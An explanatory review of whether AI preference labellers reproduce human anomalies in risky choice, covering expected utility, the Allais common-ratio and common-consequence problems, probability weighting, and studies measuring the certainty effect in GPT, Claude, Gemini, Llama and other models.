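# Whether AI labellers reproduce human anomalies in risky choice

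## Expected utility, the human anomalies and AI preference labels

An AI labeller is a language model that judges which of two options or answers is better, to produce training data for another model. People used to make most of these judgments, but human annotation is expensive at the scale training requires, and language models now make many of them.

Experiments in psychology and economics show that many people choosing between gambles violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in a predictable direction. The use of AI labellers raises the question of whether language models do the same, and studies disagree. Some find that models reproduce the human pattern or show a stronger version of it. Others find that the pattern disappears or that models show a different one.

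Human anomalies in risky choice could appear in a model's choices between money gambles, in its preference labels, or in a reward model trained on those labels. Most of the evidence concerns choices between gambles, and a result in one of these three settings may not hold in the others. The human findings in this section all come from choices between gambles or bets.

### Lotteries, utility and the independence axiom

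A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. "$4,000 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is "$3,000 for sure", which has a single outcome with probability 1. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its money outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The first lottery has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200 and the second has $3,000, so a person who cared only about average winnings would choose the first.

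Expected utility is the same sum with each outcome replaced by its utility, a number for how much the chooser wants it:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a choice of holidays to show how utilities are assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller would find a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every choice unchanged. We can therefore set u($0) = 0 in the algebra below.

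John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Two of the axioms are that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences do not run in a circle. The independence axiom is the one that people break in the experiments discussed here. It holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two a person prefers. For lotteries A, B and C, and any proportion q greater than 0 and at most 1:

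A is better than B exactly when qA + (1 − q)C is better than qB + (1 − q)C

Here qA + (1 − q)C means playing A with probability q and C otherwise. Suppose a coin toss decides. On tails the person gets C whatever they chose, so the choice can only matter on heads, and on heads it is a choice between A and B. Expected utility satisfies the axiom automatically, because it is linear in the probabilities:

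EU(qA + (1 − q)C) − EU(qB + (1 − q)C) = q × [EU(A) − EU(B)]

The third lottery drops out, and multiplying by a positive q cannot change the sign of what remains.

Expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk. A cautious person's utility for money might be its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The sure $3,000 then has a utility of 54.8, and the 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, so this person takes the sure sum and gives up $200 of expected value. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four gives expected utilities of 13.7 for a 25% chance of $3,000 and 12.6 for a 20% chance of $4,000, so the person still chooses the $3,000 option. If utility is a power of the sum of money, anyone with an exponent below about 0.78 chooses the $3,000 option in both problems, while a less cautious person with a higher exponent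 chooses the $4,000 option in both. A language model that always chooses the safer option is therefore risk-averse but doesn't violate any axiom.

### The common-ratio problem

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, gave people this pair of choices and another pair. Such pairs are called Allais problems, after the French economist Maurice Allais, who devised the first in 1953. The table shows the 1979 results, which *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) restates in dollars.

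| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, with a sure sum | $3,000 for sure | $4,000 at 80% | 80% |
| Common ratio, both options risky | $3,000 at 25% | $4,000 at 20% | 35% |
| Common consequence, with a sure sum | $2,400 for sure | $2,500 at 33%, $2,400 at 66%, nothing at 1% | 82% |
| Common consequence, both options risky | $2,400 at 34% | $2,500 at 33% | 17% |

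In the common-ratio pair, the second choice is the first with both probabilities of winning divided by four. That is the same as mixing each option with "nothing" in the proportion one to three, so the independence axiom applies directly. A person who takes the sure $3,000 reveals that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

A person who then prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 reveals that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

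Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), the opposite of the first. No values of u(3,000) and u(4,000) satisfy both, whatever the person's taste for risk. Nobandegani and colleagues write the general case with a common factor r. The expected utility of the $4,000 option minus that of the $3,000 option is r × [0.8 × u(4,000) − u(3,000)], so r changes the size of the difference but never its sign.

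Differences in taste do not explain the clash between the majority choices. If each respondent had their own utility function and followed expected utility theory, everyone who took the sure $3,000 would also take a 25% chance of $3,000, and nobody else would, so the two shares would be equal. They were 80% and 35%. If the same people answered both questions and none of them was indifferent, at least 45% must have switched from the safer option to the riskier one. Random error can also open a gap between the shares, but how much of this gap it can explain is a separate question.

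### The common-consequence problem

Here both options contain the same 66% chance of some sum z, and only z changes between the two choices. The riskier option adds a 33% chance of $2,500, the safer one a 34% chance of $2,400. When z is $2,400, the safer option turns into $2,400 for sure. When z is nothing, both options are long shots. The terms with z cancel:

EU(riskier) − EU(safer) = 0.33 × u(2,500) − 0.34 × u(2,400)

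So z should not affect the choice, but in 1979 it did. When z made the safer option a sure sum, 82% of people chose that option, compared with 17% when z was zero.

The riskier option's expected value is only $9 higher in both choices, at $2,409 against $2,400 in the first and $825 against $816 in the second. In the common-ratio pair, it is $200 higher in the first choice and $50 higher in the second. A language model that simply computes expected values will therefore pick the riskier option in all four choices and look perfectly consistent.

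Allais's own version had much larger prizes. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) describes people choosing first between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and then between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The first choice implies 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the opposite inequality. Neth leaves open whether such preferences are irrational, since the fact that people have them is enough when the aim is to describe real people.

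The effect also appears when no percentages are stated and when the respondents are finance professionals. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a common-consequence problem with payoffs that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, one option paid $25,000 whatever the index did, and 68% took it. The second choice removed the payment from both options if the index fell or rose only a little, and 23% took the safer one. Overall, 53% of the managers made the pair of choices that violates independence in the usual direction. In a parallel test with 98 Stanford students, which used bets of $10 and $30 on a football game, 46% made the violating pair. One student in ten, drawn at random, was paid real money based on one of their choices.

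Tversky and Kahneman also review evidence on whether real payment changes people's answers. In a study of several hundred subjects, Colin Camerer found that those who actually played their gambles gave essentially the same answers as those who did not. Some other studies found differences, but none large enough to overturn a qualitative conclusion. This evidence is relevant to language models because they answer every gamble as a hypothetical one.

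### The certainty effect and probability weighting

In both 1979 pairs, the majority choice changes when the safer option is no longer certain. The certainty effect, the extra weight people give to an outcome because it is certain, explains the direction of the violations. A certain $3,000 attracts people more than the difference between 100% and 80% warrants, but when neither option is certain, chances of 25% and 20% look much alike to them.

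In probability weighting, the chooser replaces a stated probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is typically higher than p when p is small and lower when p is large. The weight measures how much the probability counts in the choice, not what the chooser believes the probability to be. In an example from Neth, Bob knows that a coin is fair and values money in proportion to its amount, yet he will pay only 10 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on heads. He believes the probability of heads is 0.5 but gives it a decision weight of 0.1.

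Tversky and Kahneman proposed this weighting function for gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the formula returns p undistorted. When γ is below 1, the curve is an inverted S, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) also gives another common form, Drazen Prelec's w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), which has the same general shape.

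To estimate the curve, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble and its expected value next to a descending series of sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second, finer series then narrowed down the point where the preference switched. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, compared with an expected value of $5, and a 95% chance of $100 at $78, compared with an expected value of $95. The median γ for gains across students was 0.61.

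With γ = 0.61, the formula gives a probability of 0.05 a weight of 0.13 and a probability of 0.95 a weight of 0.79. The first weight is more than twice the actual probability, and the second is about a sixth lower than the actual probability.

The same parameters reproduce the common-ratio pattern. Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function over gains and losses, and the students' median fit for gains was v(x) = x^0.88, which is only slightly curved. This function values $3,000 at 0.78 times as much as $4,000. A person with these parameters prefers the sure $3,000 because 0.78 exceeds w(0.8)/w(1), which is 0.61. When both options are risky, the threshold is w(0.20)/w(0.25), which is 0.26/0.29, or 0.90, so the person prefers the $4,000 option. If probabilities were not distorted, the threshold would be 0.80 in both problems, and the same person would choose the $4,000 option each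 time. The switch therefore comes from the weighting function, because the curvature of the value function cannot produce it.

It also explains the common-consequence pair. Going from $2,400 for sure to the riskier option means accepting a 99% chance of winning something, and 1 − w(0.99) is 0.088. In the other choice the chance of winning drops from 34% to 33%, and the weight drops by 0.005. One percentage point costs about seventeen times as much at the top of the scale. (Tversky and Kahneman call the function a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the value at 0.99 is an extrapolation.)

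People can violate the independence axiom even when no option offers a sure outcome. Prelec found that most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When a 32% chance of $20,000 is added to both options, most people instead prefer a 32% chance of $20,000 plus a 1% chance of $30,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. A test that only compares sure sums with gambles will miss these violations, and a model could pass such a test while still distorting small probabilities.

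### How a verdict becomes training data

In the usual procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and developers store the prompt with the winner and the loser. They use many such records to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Developers then train the original language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. With AI feedback, a language model does the judging. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, an influential early method, the model generates two responses and an AI evaluator selects one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*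 (2026) describes the purpose of such methods as replacing the preferences that human evaluators would have given. Liu and colleagues write that, in statistical terms, an AI proxy replaces the human probability of preferring one response, and that the open questions are how closely the proxy matches people and how its bias affects the later steps.

The link between labels and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

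P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of winning. A lead of 1.39 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 80%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every score leaves each probability unchanged. A verdict may be a hard label, which records only the winner, or a soft label, which records each option's probability of winning. How developers word the question and extract the labeller's answer can also matter.

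Real labelling data seldom contain a bare pair of gambles. The closest everyday case would be a choice between two pieces of advice. For example, a user asks whether to accept a settlement or go to court, and the labeller must compare an answer that recommends the certain payment with one that recommends the lawsuit. A certainty effect could affect the labeller's choice, but so could the answers' tone, length or quality of legal reasoning. A result about gambles is therefore only indirect evidence about labels.

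### Measuring the shift towards the sure option

Human and machine results can be compared using the shift towards the sure option. This is the share choosing the safer option when it is certain, minus the share choosing its counterpart when both options are risky. The shift is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 in the common-ratio problem of 1979 and 0.82 − 0.17 = 0.65 in the common-consequence problem. It is 0.45 for the money managers and 0.30 for the Stanford students. Because human values vary, a model's shift is most informative when people have answered the same problem.

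Caution alone does not produce a shift, because a chooser who always takes the safer option has a shift of 1 − 1 = 0. The shift is also zero (0 − 0) for a chooser who always maximises expected value in these problems.

The shift is the share of people who violated independence in the usual direction minus the share who violated it in the opposite direction. Among the money managers, 53% violated it in the usual direction. The published shares imply that another 8% refused the sure sum and then took the safer of the two risky options, which leaves a shift of 45 points. For the students, the corresponding figures are 46% and 16%. A shift of zero could therefore mean that everyone chose consistently, or that many people violated independence but in equal numbers in each direction.

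A model *inherits* the human pattern if its shift on a problem is similar to the human one, *amplifies* it if its shift is larger, and *removes* it if its shift is near zero. It *reverses* the pattern if its shift is negative, meaning it chooses the safer option more often when that option is risky than when it is sure. The terms have no sharp boundaries. A shift of 0.20 where people show 0.45 is a weakened human pattern, and the number describes it better than any of the four terms.

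For people, the share is the proportion of respondents. For a language model, it is usually the proportion of repeated answers or of reworded versions of a problem. A model that gives the same answer every time can score only 1, 0 or −1 on a single pair, so one pair is not enough to tell whether it amplifies the human pattern by a little or a lot. For labels, the share is the proportion of verdicts that favour the safer answer, or the average probability if the labels are soft. For a reward model, it is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the two scores.

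## The view that AI labellers inherit or amplify the human pattern

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then tune them on answers that people wrote or approved. According to the inheritance view, models pick up human attitudes to risk from this training, including those that violate the independence axiom, and apply them when labelling. The evidence comes from experiments on models' own choices, either between money gambles or between courses of action in a short scenario. None of the researchers cited in this section collected preference labels or trained a reward model.

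### How a model could acquire the pattern

A base model is a language model before any tuning, and it learns only to continue text. Its training data contain investment advice, stories about decisions and proverbs such as "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". If people's writing reflects their preference for sure sums, the model will learn that a passage about a choice between a sure sum and a gamble is more likely to continue with someone taking the sure sum.

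Tuning is a second possible route. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with suitable answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Raters who like advice to take a guaranteed outcome will reward the model for giving it. To produce a shift, though, they would have to favour the safer option more strongly when it is certain than when it is only more likely to pay, rather than just like caution in general.

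Imitation can also exaggerate a pattern. Suppose a model has learnt the 1979 common-ratio shares exactly, so it gives the safer option a probability of 80% when that option is certain and 35% when both options are risky. If its answers are drawn at random with these probabilities, its shift will be 0.45, the same as people's. But researchers often have models give their most probable answer instead. This model would then always choose the sure $3,000 and never the 25% chance of $3,000, so its shift would be 1. A labeller that always gives its more probable verdict would exaggerate the pattern in its hard labels by the same amount.

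### The certainty effect before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, looked for the certainty effect in models with and without tuning. They wrote three prompt templates and varied the prizes (between $2,400 and $5,000), the order of the options, and whether chances were stated as probabilities or percentages. This gave 336 control prompts, in which both options were risky, and 504 treatment prompts, in which the safer option was certain. Their example is the common-ratio problem of 1979. Their bias score for the certainty effect is the shift towards the sure option, averaged over these prizes and wordings.

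| Model | Tuning | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 |

In all three families, the tuned models scored higher than the base model, and the one model tuned on human feedback scored highest. These models are now several generations old, so their scores do not describe the labellers developers use today.

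DaVinci-003's score of 0.67 is well above the human shift of 0.45 on the common-ratio problem and close to the human shift of 0.65 on the common-consequence problem. The comparison is rough because Itzhak and colleagues did not give their prompts to people, and they averaged over prizes that the 1979 respondents never saw. The human shares also mix people with different tastes, whereas each score comes from a single model. The treatment set is also 50% larger than the control set, so the prompts can't all form matched pairs, and a different mix of prizes or wordings could account for part of a score.

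DaVinci-003's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when Itzhak and colleagues put one unrelated example, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, before each problem. The model therefore amplified the human pattern without the example and roughly matched it with the example. (Itzhak and colleagues use "amplify" differently, for a rise from a base model to its tuned version.) GPT-4 scored 0.20 with one example, less than half the human shift. The researchers report that format for GPT-4 because it sometimes declined to choose without an example, but they got similar results when it did answer without one.

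### Whether tuning is the cause

The T5 family gives only weak support to the idea that tuning creates the certainty effect, because the difference between its scores of 0.09 and 0.17 was not statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the prompts as independent gives each score a standard error of at most 0.035, and the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 0.05. T5's difference of 0.08 is less than two standard errors, while Mistral's difference of 0.26 is more than five. The real uncertainty is larger in both cases, because all the prompts came from three templates.

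The untuned Mistral is a more serious problem for the idea. Its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the researchers showed it a few examples of the question format, slightly above the tuned Mistral's score without examples. The examples were about unrelated choices, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to prefer certainty. Plausibly, the base model had already learnt the preference from text and needed only to see how to answer, in which case instruction tuning revealed the pattern but didn't create it. However, the other base models' scores stayed low with examples, so this explanation may apply only to Mistral.

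A base model can score zero without having consistent preferences. In a separate test with consumer products, the untuned GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. If it did the same with gambles, its certainty score would be zero because the researchers varied the order of the options. Itzhak and colleagues also used different methods to read the models' answers. For tuned models they read the generated reply, while for base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, correcting for how likely the model was to produce a phrase such as "Option 2" in general.

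The evidence on human feedback comes from a single comparison, between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. OpenAI did not publish the details of their training, so the two models may differ in other ways, and Itzhak and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether human feedback alone caused the rise. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning, so their scores cannot show the effect of human feedback.

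### Preferences and beliefs in later models

If models learn the pattern from human text and human approval, later models, which have had more training of both kinds, might be expected to show more of it. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2022 and 2024. From each company they took a large model, a smaller one from the same generation and an older one. They asked each model sixteen classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample reveals. The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are.

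On preference questions, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older models to give the human-like answer and 23 points less likely to give the rational one. But on belief questions, they were 41 points more likely to give the rational answer and 33 points less likely to give the human-like one.

Model size had a similar but less certain effect. The rate of rational answers was 33 points lower in larger models than in smaller ones on preference questions, and 24 points higher on belief questions. Larger models also gave human-like answers to preference questions at a rate 22 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports a more human-like pattern in newer models but does not establish one in larger models. The companies have not published the sizes of most of these models, and the researchers relied on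 unofficial estimates for several.

The contrast between the two kinds of question fits the imitation account fairly well. Belief questions usually have a correct answer that a more capable model can work out, but preference questions don't, so the model may fall back on what people tend to say. Bini and colleagues conjecture another cause, that advanced models rely more on human feedback. However, they report that all twelve models, including the older ones, were trained with human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

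The results also differ greatly between questions, which the overall trend does not reflect. The table shows how often the four large models gave the human-like answer to each preference question.

| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
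| Distorting stated probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging linked gambles in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience when a reward is near | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

None of the six is an Allais problem. The third comes closest because it involves probability weighting, the usual explanation for the Allais choices. None of the four models gave the human-like answer to it in 100 attempts. GPT-4 answered rationally 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like. The trend towards human-like preferences in these models therefore comes from other anomalies and does not show a growing certainty effect.

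Bini and colleagues also tried tasks closer to everyday finance. They showed six of the models 1,000 charts of share prices and asked how much of a fixed sum to invest. Larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, as people's do, although one of the two measures was not significant for the GPT models. Even on questions of belief, the larger models were not always rational. In a forecasting task, they judged the next value in a series almost correctly, but when forecasting five steps ahead, they expected past movements to persist for too long, as people do.

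### How models weigh small probabilities

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, estimated the shape of the weighting curve for three commercial models from a series of choices, with 300 runs each. They showed each model lists of paired gambles. In the first list, option A was always a 30% chance of 20 and a 70% chance of 5. Option B was a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of a prize that rose from 34 in the first row to 850 in the last. The model had to name the row after which it would switch from A to B.

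A chooser who maximises expected value switches after row 7, where the large prize is 75. Someone who overweights small probabilities, such as the 10% chance in this list, switches sooner, and a cautious person switches later. One list cannot separate the two effects, so a second list offered a 90% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of 15 against a 70% chance of a larger prize. A cautious person switches later in both lists. Someone who overweights small probabilities also underweights a 70% chance, so they switch sooner in the first list and later in the second.

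Jia and colleagues used the two switching points to estimate the curvature of the value function and η, the exponent in Prelec's weighting function. An η below 1 produces the inverted S seen in humans, and an η above 1 produces the opposite shape. The table gives their average exponents, the weight each implies for a 10% chance, and the choices the fitted curves imply in the common-ratio problem.

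| Chooser | Average η | Weight of a 10% chance | Implied choices in the common-ratio problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 0.69 | 0.169 | Sure sum, then the riskier option |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.76 | 0.152 | Sure sum, then the riskier option |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | 0.88 | 0.125 | Safer option both times |
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 1.18 | 0.069 | Safer option both times |

Claude-3-Opus comes closest to the human sample. Its fitted value function makes $3,000 worth 0.82 times as much as $4,000. It chooses the safer option if this ratio exceeds 0.73 when the $3,000 is certain, or 0.86 when both options are risky. It therefore takes the $3,000 when that is certain but switches to the $4,000 gamble when both options are risky, as people do. Gemini-1.0-Pro distorts probabilities in the same direction as people do, but too little to produce the switch. ChatGPT-4-Turbo does not follow the human pattern,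 because it treats a 10% chance as about 7%. The last column of the table extrapolates from gambles that never included a certain option, so it cannot replace a direct test.

The averages also changed with the prompt. When the prompt described a person's age, sex, education, marital status and home area, and asked the model to consider how that person would decide, ChatGPT-4-Turbo's exponent fell from above 1 to 0.85, which is on the human side, while Gemini-1.0-Pro's rose from below 1 to 1.22. Jia and colleagues conclude that models generally resemble people in avoiding risk, disliking losses and overweighting small probabilities. All three models were risk-averse on average, but risk aversion is compatible with expected utility theory. Probability weighting bears more directly on the Allais problems, and one of the three models showed the opposite of the human pattern there.

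### Choices in words and in bare numbers

If models learn risk attitudes from human writing, they should act most like people when a problem resembles human writing. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models seven scenarios described in words, ranging from a career change to a naval crisis. Each scenario offered a choice between a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, all with the same expected value. One version described the outcomes as gains and the other as ways to limit losses. People typically accept more risk when they face losses.

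In a border dispute, 68% of the models' answers favoured the certain option in the gain version and 25% did in the loss version. In the naval crisis, the figures were 55% and 24%. The career scenario reversed the pattern, with 42% choosing the certain option in the gain version and 87% in the loss version. In a business merger and a trade dispute, answers differed little between the two versions. Models that reason step by step were no more consistent than the others. One of them, OpenAI's o3, calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military answers but took significantly more risk in the loss versions of two of the four military scenarios.

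The largest effect came from a sports scenario, in which the share choosing the certain option fell from 89% to 8%. This is weak evidence of a bias, because the two versions describe different situations. The team is level in the gain version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. Half a point would not help a team that far behind, so a sensible coach might well gamble.

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same structure in mathematical notation, and the effect disappeared. GPT-4o called the options equally good in 196 of 200 runs and o3 in all 200. When Payne made them choose, both took the certain option in every valid run, whether the problem involved gains or losses. He concludes that the bias comes from the language of a scenario. However, o3's answers to the mathematical version assume that value rises linearly with the outcome, which makes the three options equal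 by definition. The test therefore removed the story and supplied a decision rule at the same time.

These are framing effects, not violations of independence. Every version included a certain option, so the results cannot show a shift towards it, and the preference for certainty in the mathematical version may just be a way to break ties. The findings are still relevant to labelling because labellers mostly compare prose. A model that handles bare gambles consistently could show a human bias when it compares two pieces of advice, although the career scenario suggests that the bias could go in either direction.

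### Copying what people reportedly do

Models can also encounter reports of human anomalies, since their training data include psychology papers. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 respond to such reports. In one experiment, they described two currencies of equal value and told the models which one people preferred. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other and a sure sum in a single currency. When the sure sum was also 10 units, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference, taking the sure sum only if it came in the favoured currency. When the sure sum was 5 units, so following the preference could mean giving up half the expected value, 17% of runs still followed it.

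The models copied people even when the report revealed nothing about people's preferences. In a second experiment, people had reportedly chosen 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation included the inference that people preferred that currency.

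A third experiment tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The researchers showed the models an invented study in which most people either refused or accepted coin tosses with roughly equal gains and losses, then offered the models the same bets. A loss-aversion value of 1 means that gains and losses count equally. Qwen's average was 1.74 when the people in the study were loss-averse and about 0.93 when they sought gains. For GPT-4o, the values were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the study's sample size from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference, even though the smaller sample is much weaker evidence.

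Real papers had a similar effect. After reading the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o had an average value of 1.79, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. It reproduced loss aversion even though the review described it as a bias. The effect on Qwen was much smaller. Its average was 1.17 after the same abstract and 1.05 after one that reported almost no loss aversion. However, the prompt in this experiment told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model that follows this instruction will take its answers from the paper. The third experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence of copying.

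Yechiam and Tarabeih put the reports in the prompt, so their results don't show that models absorb biases from papers in their training data. They also didn't test the certainty effect. Bini and colleagues came closer by giving their twelve models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings, including the certainty effect, and telling them to avoid these mistakes. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, the models gave 29 percentage points fewer rational answers than when told only to act as a rational investor. Human-like answers rose by 20 points, although the evidence for this was weaker.

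## The view that AI labellers remove the human pattern

Someone who compares gambles by expected value cannot show a certainty effect, because expected value weights every outcome, including a sure one, by its probability. Many language models now work through a problem before answering, and the expected value of a simple gamble takes one line of arithmetic. According to the removal view, these models calculate the expected values, choose the gamble with the higher one and so satisfy the independence axiom where many people violate it. The evidence again comes from choices between money gambles, not from preference labels or trained reward models.

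### Why calculation would remove the pattern

A model that chooses by expected value has a shift of zero on any Allais problem if the problem states the amounts and odds, the expected values differ, and the model calculates correctly and acts on the result. Suppose the sure sum in the common-ratio problem were $3,200 instead of $3,000. Both options would then be worth $3,200 in the first choice and $800 in the second, so expected value would not determine either choice. When Payne forced GPT-4o and o3 to choose between options of equal expected value, both models took the certain option in every valid run. A model that did this, but chose at random between two risky options, would have a shift of 0.5 on the altered problem, slightly above the human shift of 0.45 on the original.

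### GPT-4 on the 1979 problems

Nobandegani and colleagues gave both 1979 problems to a 2023 version of GPT-4, with the temperature set to 0 to minimize variation in its answers. GPT-4 wrote out its calculations before each choice. It chose the riskier option, which has the higher expected value, all four times, so its shift was zero on both problems.

In both choices with a sure sum, GPT-4 added in its explanation that a risk-averse person might prefer the guaranteed amount, and in the common-ratio problem it described itself as "more risk-tolerant". It made no such remark when both options were risky. At temperature 0, a model can give the same answer whether it slightly or strongly favours the gamble, so the experiment doesn't show how close GPT-4 came to choosing the sure sum.

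These were also the published problems, which textbooks and papers have discussed for decades. GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, along with the explanation that switching between the options is inconsistent. Itzhak and colleagues varied the prizes and wording, and measured a certainty score of 0.20 for GPT-4. Their question format also differed, so familiarity with the 1979 numbers is only one possible reason for the gap.

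GPT-4 did worse when it had no odds to calculate with. In the Ellsberg problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. GPT-4 preferred a bet on red to a bet on yellow, but then preferred a bet on "yellow or black" to a bet on "red or black". The first choice implies that red is more likely than yellow, and the second implies the opposite. Most people make the same pair of choices. Bini and colleagues found that all four of their large models also avoided unknown odds, so calculation seems to remove human anomalies only when the problem gives the odds.

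### Probability weighting in two GPT-4 models

A model that weighs probabilities correctly will not show the certainty effect on new prizes either. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) estimated weighting curves by a method close to Tversky and Kahneman's. For each of 56 gambles, they gave a model seven sure sums to accept or reject, and they repeated this 100 times. Only two of the nine models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, switched from accepting to rejecting at a single point often enough for the researchers to analyse.

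Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities in gambles involving gains, and both were less risk-averse than people. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones more strongly than people do. It was also less reliable than GPT-4 at evaluating losses, and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied.

Ross and colleagues' example prompt gives the expected value of the gamble, so the models did not have to work it out. Tversky and Kahneman's students also saw the expected value on their screens and still distorted the probabilities, so the comparison with people is reasonably fair. But the result can't show that the models would calculate expected value on their own.

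### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for this view. It compares 20 language models with 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial systems, seven were open models, and six were versions of open models saved partway through training. The models and the people all chose between the options in three pairs of gambles.

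| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 at 33% | 96 at 34% | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 at 80% | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 at 10% | 4 at 20% | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared with gains and with losses, in both orders. Some prompts stated the odds, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each prompt asked for the choice alone, one sentence of explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions per model, and the researchers asked each question ten times.

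The researchers then correlated the models' choice rates across these conditions with those of the human participants and with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected value. The seven commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their correlations with the expected-value maximiser ranged from 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models, which answer more directly, and their correlations with the maximiser were below 0.5. The open models split in the same way, and the split remained when the wording of the prompt changed.

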